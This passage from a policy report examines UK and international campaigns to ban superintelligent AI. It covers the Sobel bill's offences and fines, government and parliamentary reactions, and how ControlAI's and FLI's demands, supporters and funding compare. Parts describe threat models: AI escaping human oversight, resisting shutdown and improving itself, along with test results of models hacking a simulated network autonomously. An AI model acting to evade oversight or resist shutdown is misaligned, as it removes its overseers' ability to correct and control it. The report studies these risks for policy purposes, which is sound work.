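The court would also have to find the company at fault for either failing to consider the risk properly or going ahead regardless, when a reasonable developer with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would not have done so. If the company had ignored a prescribed precaution at the time, and the lapse was materially connected with the risk, that would be enough to establish recklessness unless there was evidence to the contrary. If it had followed every prescribed precaution, the court would consider whether the risk was foreseeable, whether the company had ignored warnings or test results,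 and what else it had done to prevent superintelligence. Plans for managing a superintelligent system once it existed would not count in the company's favour.

The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover in the previous business year, whichever is greater. For this company, with a turnover of £10 billion, the maximum is £1 billion. The £18 million figure applies only to companies with a turnover below £180 million. If the offence continued, the court could add a daily fine of up to 5% of average daily turnover. This company's turnover averages about £27.4 million a day, so the daily fine could reach £1.37 million, or £500 million over a full year.

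The court would also have to order the forfeiture of relevant items such as model weights, data and hardware, and normally their destruction. It is unclear whether the court could take this company's model, because the draft defines relevant items by their role in developing or running superintelligence itself. The maximum fine, however, would be the same for a company that recklessly improved a model's hacking skill as for one that built superintelligence.

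### Would it reach work already under way?

AI models have become good enough at hacking to make the example realistic. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated network without human help in every completed run, although nobody had deliberately planted a way in. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and the network had no active defenders, so the results do not show what an ordinary user could do to a well-guarded company. The draft bill, however, is about what a model can do, and it defines the hacking skill as gaining unauthorised access without meaningful human direction.

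Under the draft, an improvement is material if an expert would see it as a meaningful increase in ability, and going from no successes to success in every completed run very probably qualifies. A British developer that made the same advance after the bill came into force would face the presumption of substantial risk, but OpenAI would not if it had done the work entirely abroad. The draft makes no exception for models meant to help defenders find weaknesses in their own networks, although the skill involved is much the same.

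The bill is less clear about automated research. According to Self (2026), in *Burnham*, the institute's leaders wrote to the prime minister in November 2026 that companies were "now using AI to build their next models", with evidence that this was speeding up development. Whether that would be a crime depends on how much the companies' researchers approve in advance. Developers could use AI to write most of their code as long as people chose the designs and methods. They might also satisfy the clause by having someone approve each stage without much thought. The draft's definition of precursor skills disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but the draft has no such rule for automated research.

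The bill restricts abilities that models already have, so it would affect leading AI developers immediately. Mowshowitz's reassurance that a prohibition might make little difference for years does not apply to this bill.

### Parliament and the government

Sobel introduced the bill on 8 September 2026 under the Ten Minute Rule, which allows a backbencher to make a short speech for a new law. He told the Commons that nobody knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control, and that such a system would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". Pinsent Masons noted that private members' bills very rarely become law, because they get little parliamentary time and usually lack government support. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) adds that MPs often propose them to draw attention to an issue. Sobel had conceded in July that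 his bill might not produce an international agreement by itself, but argued that it would force the government to confront the threat.

Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Andy Burnham, the prime minister, asking him to support the bill and to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to pursue an international agreement, starting with "a coalition of the willing". According to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026), the signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. John McDonnell of Labour and the former Conservative minister Zac Goldsmith both signed.

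The letter is much better evidence of support for a ban than the campaign statement is, because its signatories endorsed a bill to impose one. If they were all among the campaign's 93 Westminster supporters in May, about three quarters of that group had moved from supporting regulation to supporting prohibition. Some may have been new recruits, which would make the share lower.

The government had already refused to back the bill. On the day of Sobel's speech, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government did not consider the bill the "right approach" but was exploring narrower measures against risks to national security. Earlier answers to Parliament suggest why. Baroness Lloyd wrote in November 2025 that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously", but that existing rules already regulated AI (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial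 Intelligence*, 2025). In January the government added that people still disagreed about what superintelligence is and whether anyone can achieve it (Hansard). Ministers had not settled on an alternative to the bill. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree how far its rules should go and which risks they should address.

The Commons listed the bill's second reading, normally the first debate on a bill's principles, for Friday 13 November. There is no known report of a debate or vote that day. Bills introduced under the Ten Minute Rule wait behind others on the few Fridays available, and most are never debated. On 18 November, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) announced a debate led by a Plaid Cymru MP. The word "first" suggests that the Commons had not debated Sobel's bill.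 This is weak evidence, because *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate* (Mansfield, 2026) had announced a debate on the same subject for 26 October, so either that debate did not take place or "first" was wrong.

### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November, Burnham went further than his ministers had, telling a committee of MPs that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. He called on countries to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He plans to use the G20 presidency to negotiate a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists its four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should also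 serve good purposes and stay out of the hands of "bad actors".

None of these guardrails prohibits building superintelligence. A company could disclose the dangers, let in independent experts and keep building. The principle of human control might imply a ban if governments concluded, as Sobel has, that nobody can control such a system. The AI Security Institute's letter gave some support for that conclusion, since the institute found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable AI. But Burnham did not draw that conclusion. He asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with testing, but he did not announce a law requiring either. He adopted the parliamentarians' suggestion of using the G20 but not their request for a prohibition.

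### Two objections to the bill itself

Even a government that wanted a ban might hesitate over the definitions. ControlAI's bill defines superintelligence by the harm it could do to the state and leaves technical details to regulations, which the home secretary could update as AI changes. Before prescribing precautions, the home secretary would have to explain to Parliament which threats they address and why they restrict no more than necessary. Leaving the details to regulations is sensible in a field that moves so quickly, but MPs would be voting for sentences of up to life without knowing exactly how much improvement in a skill would put a developer at risk of prosecution. Most of the regulations would also take effect without a vote unless Parliament objected.

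The other difficulty is that Britain would be acting alone. It could lose AI companies and expertise while work continued elsewhere. Sobel replies that superintelligence would be a danger to whichever country built it, not a weapon that country could wield. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, likewise argues that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. The RUSI commentary recommends banning it on British soil first and then assembling a coalition of states. If these writers are right, Britain gives up nothing worth having by renouncing superintelligence. The argument is weaker for the precursors, such as automated research and models that can find security flaws. These are valuable well before anyone reaches superintelligence, and British companies would have to restrict them while foreign rivals did not. The draft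 also requires plans in case someone develops superintelligence abroad, which a domestic ban cannot prevent.

A similar law in the United States would greatly reduce that cost. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed one in September 2026, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. The definition also covers AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The act would ban such systems permanently and pause other advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had set safety rules. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison,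 and companies a "corporate death penalty". The United States would also pursue international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere. Pinsent Masons thought the proposal unlikely to advance, since the Trump administration and the Republican majority in Congress favour AI development. ControlAI says it is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans, but the sponsors' summary mentions neither ControlAI nor FLI, and there is no documented evidence that either helped write the act.

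## How the two efforts overlap and differ

ControlAI's campaigns outside Britain have brought its demands closer to FLI's. The text that UK parliamentarians signed asks only for binding regulation, not a ban. ControlAI's Canadian text asks Canada to negotiate an international "trust but verify" regime that would prohibit the development of superintelligence. The phrase comes from Cold War arms control and here suggests a treaty that would let countries check each other's compliance.

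The Canadian page lists 13 supporters from several parties, including the former cabinet ministers Steven Guilbeault and Jonathan Wilkinson, but ControlAI's home page gives a total of more than 30 Canadian supporters. The list may be out of date, or the total may include all of the roughly 20 Bloc Québécois MPs, because Martin Champoux signed on their behalf. If the total does include them, more than half of ControlAI's Canadian supporters were added through Champoux's signature.

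ControlAI copied much of its German page from the Canadian one. On it, ControlAI promises to protect Germans but then writes that "Canada should negotiate" the treaty, and it invites members of the House of Lords to sign. ControlAI evidently published the page before finishing it, so it is poor evidence of what its one listed supporter, Matthias David Mieves, agreed to.

ControlAI's *Sign our open statement* asks governments for "binding rules to prevent the development of dangerous AI models" and does not mention superintelligence. But the online tool that ControlAI offers the public for writing to MPs asks for a law prohibiting superintelligence. A British MP could therefore receive a constituent's letter demanding a ban and, in the same week, a request from ControlAI's staff to sign the open statement.

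| Text | Demand | Who could lift a ban, and on what grounds |
|---|---|---|
| FLI's Statement | Prohibition on developing superintelligence | Names nobody; requires scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public buy-in |
| ControlAI's UK campaign statement | Binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems | Contains no ban |
| ControlAI's public statement | Binding rules to prevent dangerous AI models | Does not specify |
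| ControlAI's Canadian text | International prohibition with verification | Does not specify; presumably the countries that agreed to it |
| Sobel bill | Criminal ban in the UK and a duty to seek an international one | Parliament, by repealing the law, on any grounds |

The Statement rules out lifting the prohibition before both of its conditions are met, but it doesn't require anyone to lift it afterwards. Requiring public buy-in in effect gives the public a veto, even over a superintelligence that every scientist considered safe. None of ControlAI's texts gives the public that power. If the Sobel bill became law, a later Parliament could repeal it without consulting scientists or voters.

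The two organisations' definitions explain part of this difference. FLI defines superintelligence by how well it performs cognitive tasks, so a safe superintelligence is conceivable, and it makes sense to say when people may build one. ControlAI's Canadian text defines it as AI that could, without human direction, undermine a country's security, escape human oversight and destabilise international relations. A system that people could reliably control would not meet that definition, however capable it was, so there is less need to say when the ban should end. The two campaigns could therefore disagree about an AI system that outperformed every mathematician, lawyer and general but that its operators could always switch off. The Statement would require scientific consensus and public approval before anyone built it, while the Canadian text would not count it as superintelligence.

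Regulation and prohibition may differ less in practice than on paper. David Krueger, a machine learning researcher at the University of Montreal who endorsed the Canadian campaign, argues that developers could not currently comply with effective regulation because they do not understand their own systems. If he is right, strict regulation would work as a ban until their understanding improved, which is roughly how Stuart Russell interprets the Statement. But the UK campaign statement does not say how strict the regulation should be, so a lawmaker could sign it and then vote for rules that every leading company already meets.

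### Messages

FLI and ControlAI both warn of extinction, but ControlAI gives it much more prominence. Extinction comes last in the Statement's list of harms, while visitors to ControlAI's home page immediately read that experts consider it a risk "on par with nuclear war". *Sign the Statement on Superintelligence*, a page of ready-made social media posts for FLI's supporters, does not mention extinction. The posts urge people to take their future "back from Big Tech" and complain that AI companies have fewer rules to follow than a neighbourhood deli. They also simplify the Statement's demand, with most calling for a "ban" and only two of the eight mentioning public buy-in.

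Consent is nonetheless central to FLI's case. In Hardin's press release, Anthony Aguirre complains that nobody developing these systems "has been asking humanity if this is OK". This argument does not depend on how likely a catastrophe is, which helps explain how FLI brought together people with such different worries. The drawback of such a broad coalition is that its members can mean different things by "superintelligence". The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, one of the best-known signatories, objected to AI that imitates humans, grooms children and makes money from advertising, and said that this is what big technology companies mean by the word. FLI uses it differently, and the prohibition it proposes would not remove the products that Gordon-Levitt dislikes.

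ControlAI and its allies talk more about defence than FLI does. In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (2026), the former defence secretary Lord Browne compares superintelligence with nuclear weapons. He recalls that some scientists feared the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere, but calculated beforehand that this was extraordinarily unlikely. Browne argues that leading AI scientists are now saying the opposite, because they see no technical means of controlling a system more intelligent than people. He adds that a bomb cannot improve itself, copy itself or resist being shut down. The comparison is a good argument for making developers show that their work is safe, but it is little help in estimating the odds of disaster, since nobody has done an equivalent calculation for superintelligence.

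The language of national security also appeals to people who want Britain to build more AI. Ahmed quotes Baroness Berger, who complains that the UK is "completely reliant on American and Chinese AI models" and wants investment in British AI as well as guardrails. Browne also talks about AI sovereignty, but he means that humans must stay in control. A minister could satisfy part of Berger's request by funding British developers without doing anything towards the ban Browne wants. That funding might even intensify the competition that ControlAI regards as the source of the danger.

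Both campaigns contrast superintelligence with useful, specialised AI. FLI praises controllable tools for health, energy and education, and ControlAI's UK text praises AI that advances science and medicine. This contrast lets politicians support a ban without seeming hostile to technology. It is harder to apply to the leading companies' main products, because one general-purpose model can write software, draft letters and help with research. One commenter on Mowshowitz's post argued that the Statement should also have prohibited artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks, because its owners could make it superintelligent by adding hardware or running many copies. Another commenter agreed with the aim but doubted that enough people would sign. The Statement leaves open how to handle AI that could be made superintelligent, while the Sobel bill tries to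 address this by restricting the precursors of superintelligence.

The US government has used "Super Intelligence" as a name for all AI since September 2026, so a call to ban superintelligence could now sound to Americans like a call to ban AI. Sriram Krishnan had already described the Statement that way. There is no documented effect on either campaign so far.

### Shared supporters and money

At least six people have backed both efforts. Lord Browne is on ControlAI's list of supporters and writes that he signed FLI's Statement along with more than 800 other prominent figures. Several other British parliamentarians signed the Statement, so he may not be the only parliamentarian to have signed both texts.

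The other five signed the Statement and endorsed ControlAI's work. Russell and Daniel Kokotajlo support the Canadian campaign, and Ahmed reports that Yuval Noah Harari has endorsed the British one. Mary Robinson praises ControlAI for informing policymakers and calls for an international agreement that covers superintelligence. Stephen Fry urged MPs to introduce ControlAI's bill, although the bill lacks the conditions in the Statement he had signed. He may have been endorsing an earlier draft, because ControlAI was seeking a sponsor for what it called a "surgical bill to regulate frontier AI systems" before Sobel took up the bill.

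Some of ControlAI's supporters were probably worried about AI before its staff met them. Lord Fairfax and Lord Strathcarron, two peers who now support ControlAI, also signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 one-sentence statement on AI extinction risk. The list of signatories doesn't give dates, but if either peer signed before ControlAI's briefings began, Ted Lieu was not the only sitting legislator who had signed such a statement by then, and ControlAI started from a slightly better position than its admirers suggest.

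The two organisations are on friendly terms. Aguirre, FLI's executive director, endorses ControlAI on its home page. He says there that anyone who builds superintelligence would first need to ensure that it is safe, a position closer to the Statement's conditions than to ControlAI's unconditional ban.

Their best-documented activity in common took place in Canada. Miotti, of ControlAI, says his organisation's work led to several hearings in the Canadian Parliament on superintelligence and other dangers of AI. He gave evidence to the same legislators as Aguirre and Max Tegmark from FLI. Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, and Krueger also gave evidence. The hearings do not show that ControlAI and FLI planned their evidence together.

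There is no public evidence that FLI funds ControlAI. FLI's *2024 Grants* and *2025 Grants* pages describe no project resembling ControlAI's, though both cover only some of FLI's grants. The 2025 page does describe a grant for online content about AI safety to HITRECORD, the production company of Gordon-Levitt, one of the Statement's most prominent signatories. This gives him a financial tie to FLI, though the grant description does not mention the Statement.

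Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype engineer who co-founded FLI, is a major funder of AI safety work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants for him to make, lists more than $1 million from him in 2026 for PauseAI Global, another group that campaigns to stop development of the most powerful AI. It lists nothing for ControlAI in its rounds from 2021 to 2026, though he could have given money in other ways. A grant from Tallinn is also weak evidence of the recipient's views on a ban. The fund recommended $777,000 in 2025 for the Foundation for American Innovation, the think tank that Dean Ball joined, and $200,000 in 2024 for Mowshowitz, who defended the Statement against Ball.

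### From signatures to law

FLI lets anyone sign its statement and puts the famous names first. ControlAI's staff talk to lawmakers in private and then publish the names of those who agree. Famous signatories can attract attention in many countries at once but have no vote in any legislature. Backbenchers attract less attention, but they can ask questions, table amendments and introduce bills, and colleagues and constituents can hold them to a public commitment.

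Both organisations say they want to create common knowledge. FLI wants people to know that many experts and public figures oppose the race to superintelligence. ControlAI, replying to a reader's comment on Miotti's summary of its results, said it wants people to know that others know about the extinction risk. Its intended audience includes journalists, video makers and the public as well as lawmakers. An MP can know that colleagues recognise the danger without knowing whether they would vote for a ban. The September 2026 letter to Andy Burnham made it clearer whether they would.

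FLI has said little about how signatures would lead to a law. Tegmark hoped that stigma would build until the US government acted, and the Statement does not say what the government should do first. Miotti describes a longer route, in which informed lawmakers and voters would persuade a critical mass of countries to take superintelligence at least as seriously as nuclear war. Those countries would pass national bans and negotiate agreements modelled on nuclear non-proliferation treaties. They could enforce these agreements with inspections and sanctions.

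Inside a parliament, ControlAI works in smaller steps, from first contact to parliamentary action. In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (2026), lgonza calls this process a funnel. Alex Sobel has gone through the whole funnel, from signing the campaign statement to introducing a bill, though the bill has not yet become law.

The two efforts differ in emphasis more than in method, since ControlAI also campaigns in public. Between December 2024 and January 2026, more than 30,000 people used its tools to send over 160,000 messages to American and British lawmakers, according to Miotti. ControlAI also worked with video makers whose channels have more than 20 million subscribers in total. It invites readers of its open statement to join "200,000+ people", but that may not be a count of signatures, because lgonza gives the same figure for ControlAI's mailing list. About a quarter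 of the people on that list live in the UK and the rest in the United States.

FLI has done more to influence legislation since the Statement. In February 2026 it launched Protect What's Human, which a notice accompanying Hardin's press release describes as a multimillion-dollar campaign for federal and state AI safety rules in the United States. In March it announced the Pro-Human AI Declaration, a set of principles from conservative, progressive and civil society groups. In its summary of the declaration, FLI warns against companies replacing people in ever more roles and concentrating power in unaccountable institutions, but does not mention superintelligence or extinction. Also in March, FLI began working with Florida's state agencies on training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI companion apps.

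In the year after October 2025, FLI added campaigns for ordinary regulation to its call for a ban on superintelligence, while ControlAI, which had begun by asking lawmakers for regulation, drafted a ban. FLI's added campaigns don't mean it has abandoned the prohibition, and its open letters page still lists the Statement. The broader campaigns may win FLI allies who care about children or jobs, but they may also leave legislators unsure whether FLI most wants a ban on superintelligence or a law about chatbots.

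In September 2026, the two efforts took similar positions on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI. Mark Brakel, the Future of Life Institute's policy director, called for pressure on AI companies to limit it immediately, according to the institute's *Media room*. He was responding to a joint statement by heads of state on controlling advanced AI. The Sobel bill, introduced 20 days earlier, would make much of this work a crime. There is no sign that Brakel coordinated his response with ControlAI.

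### Did the Statement help ControlAI recruit?

The Statement may have helped ControlAI win supporters. FLI's newsletter lists coverage by the Associated Press, Fox, the Guardian and the Washington Post. A British MP who had read about the Statement might have been more willing to accept a briefing, or less afraid of looking foolish by signing something similar. ControlAI passed 100 supporters seven weeks after FLI published the Statement.

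The dates of the signatures do not show that the Statement boosted recruitment. If lawmakers signed at a steady pace during 2025, nearly 90 had signed before the Statement appeared. García Martínez says that recruitment sped up as the list grew. If so, the number was lower and signatures may have jumped in late October, but there is no count from that month to check. Signatures came more slowly over the following winter and spring than before, which counts against a large and lasting boost, though recruitment might have slowed even more without the Statement.

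Miotti's comments that December also suggest the publicity had limited reach. He told Friedman that most lawmakers still had not heard about superintelligence and its dangers. Browne, the one lawmaker whose own account connects the two campaigns, says he signed FLI's call because he thought preventing superintelligence was the common-sense response to the risk. He does not mention ControlAI or say which text he signed first. The evidence shows only that ControlAI was recruiting before and after the Statement appeared, not that the Statement brought it any supporters.
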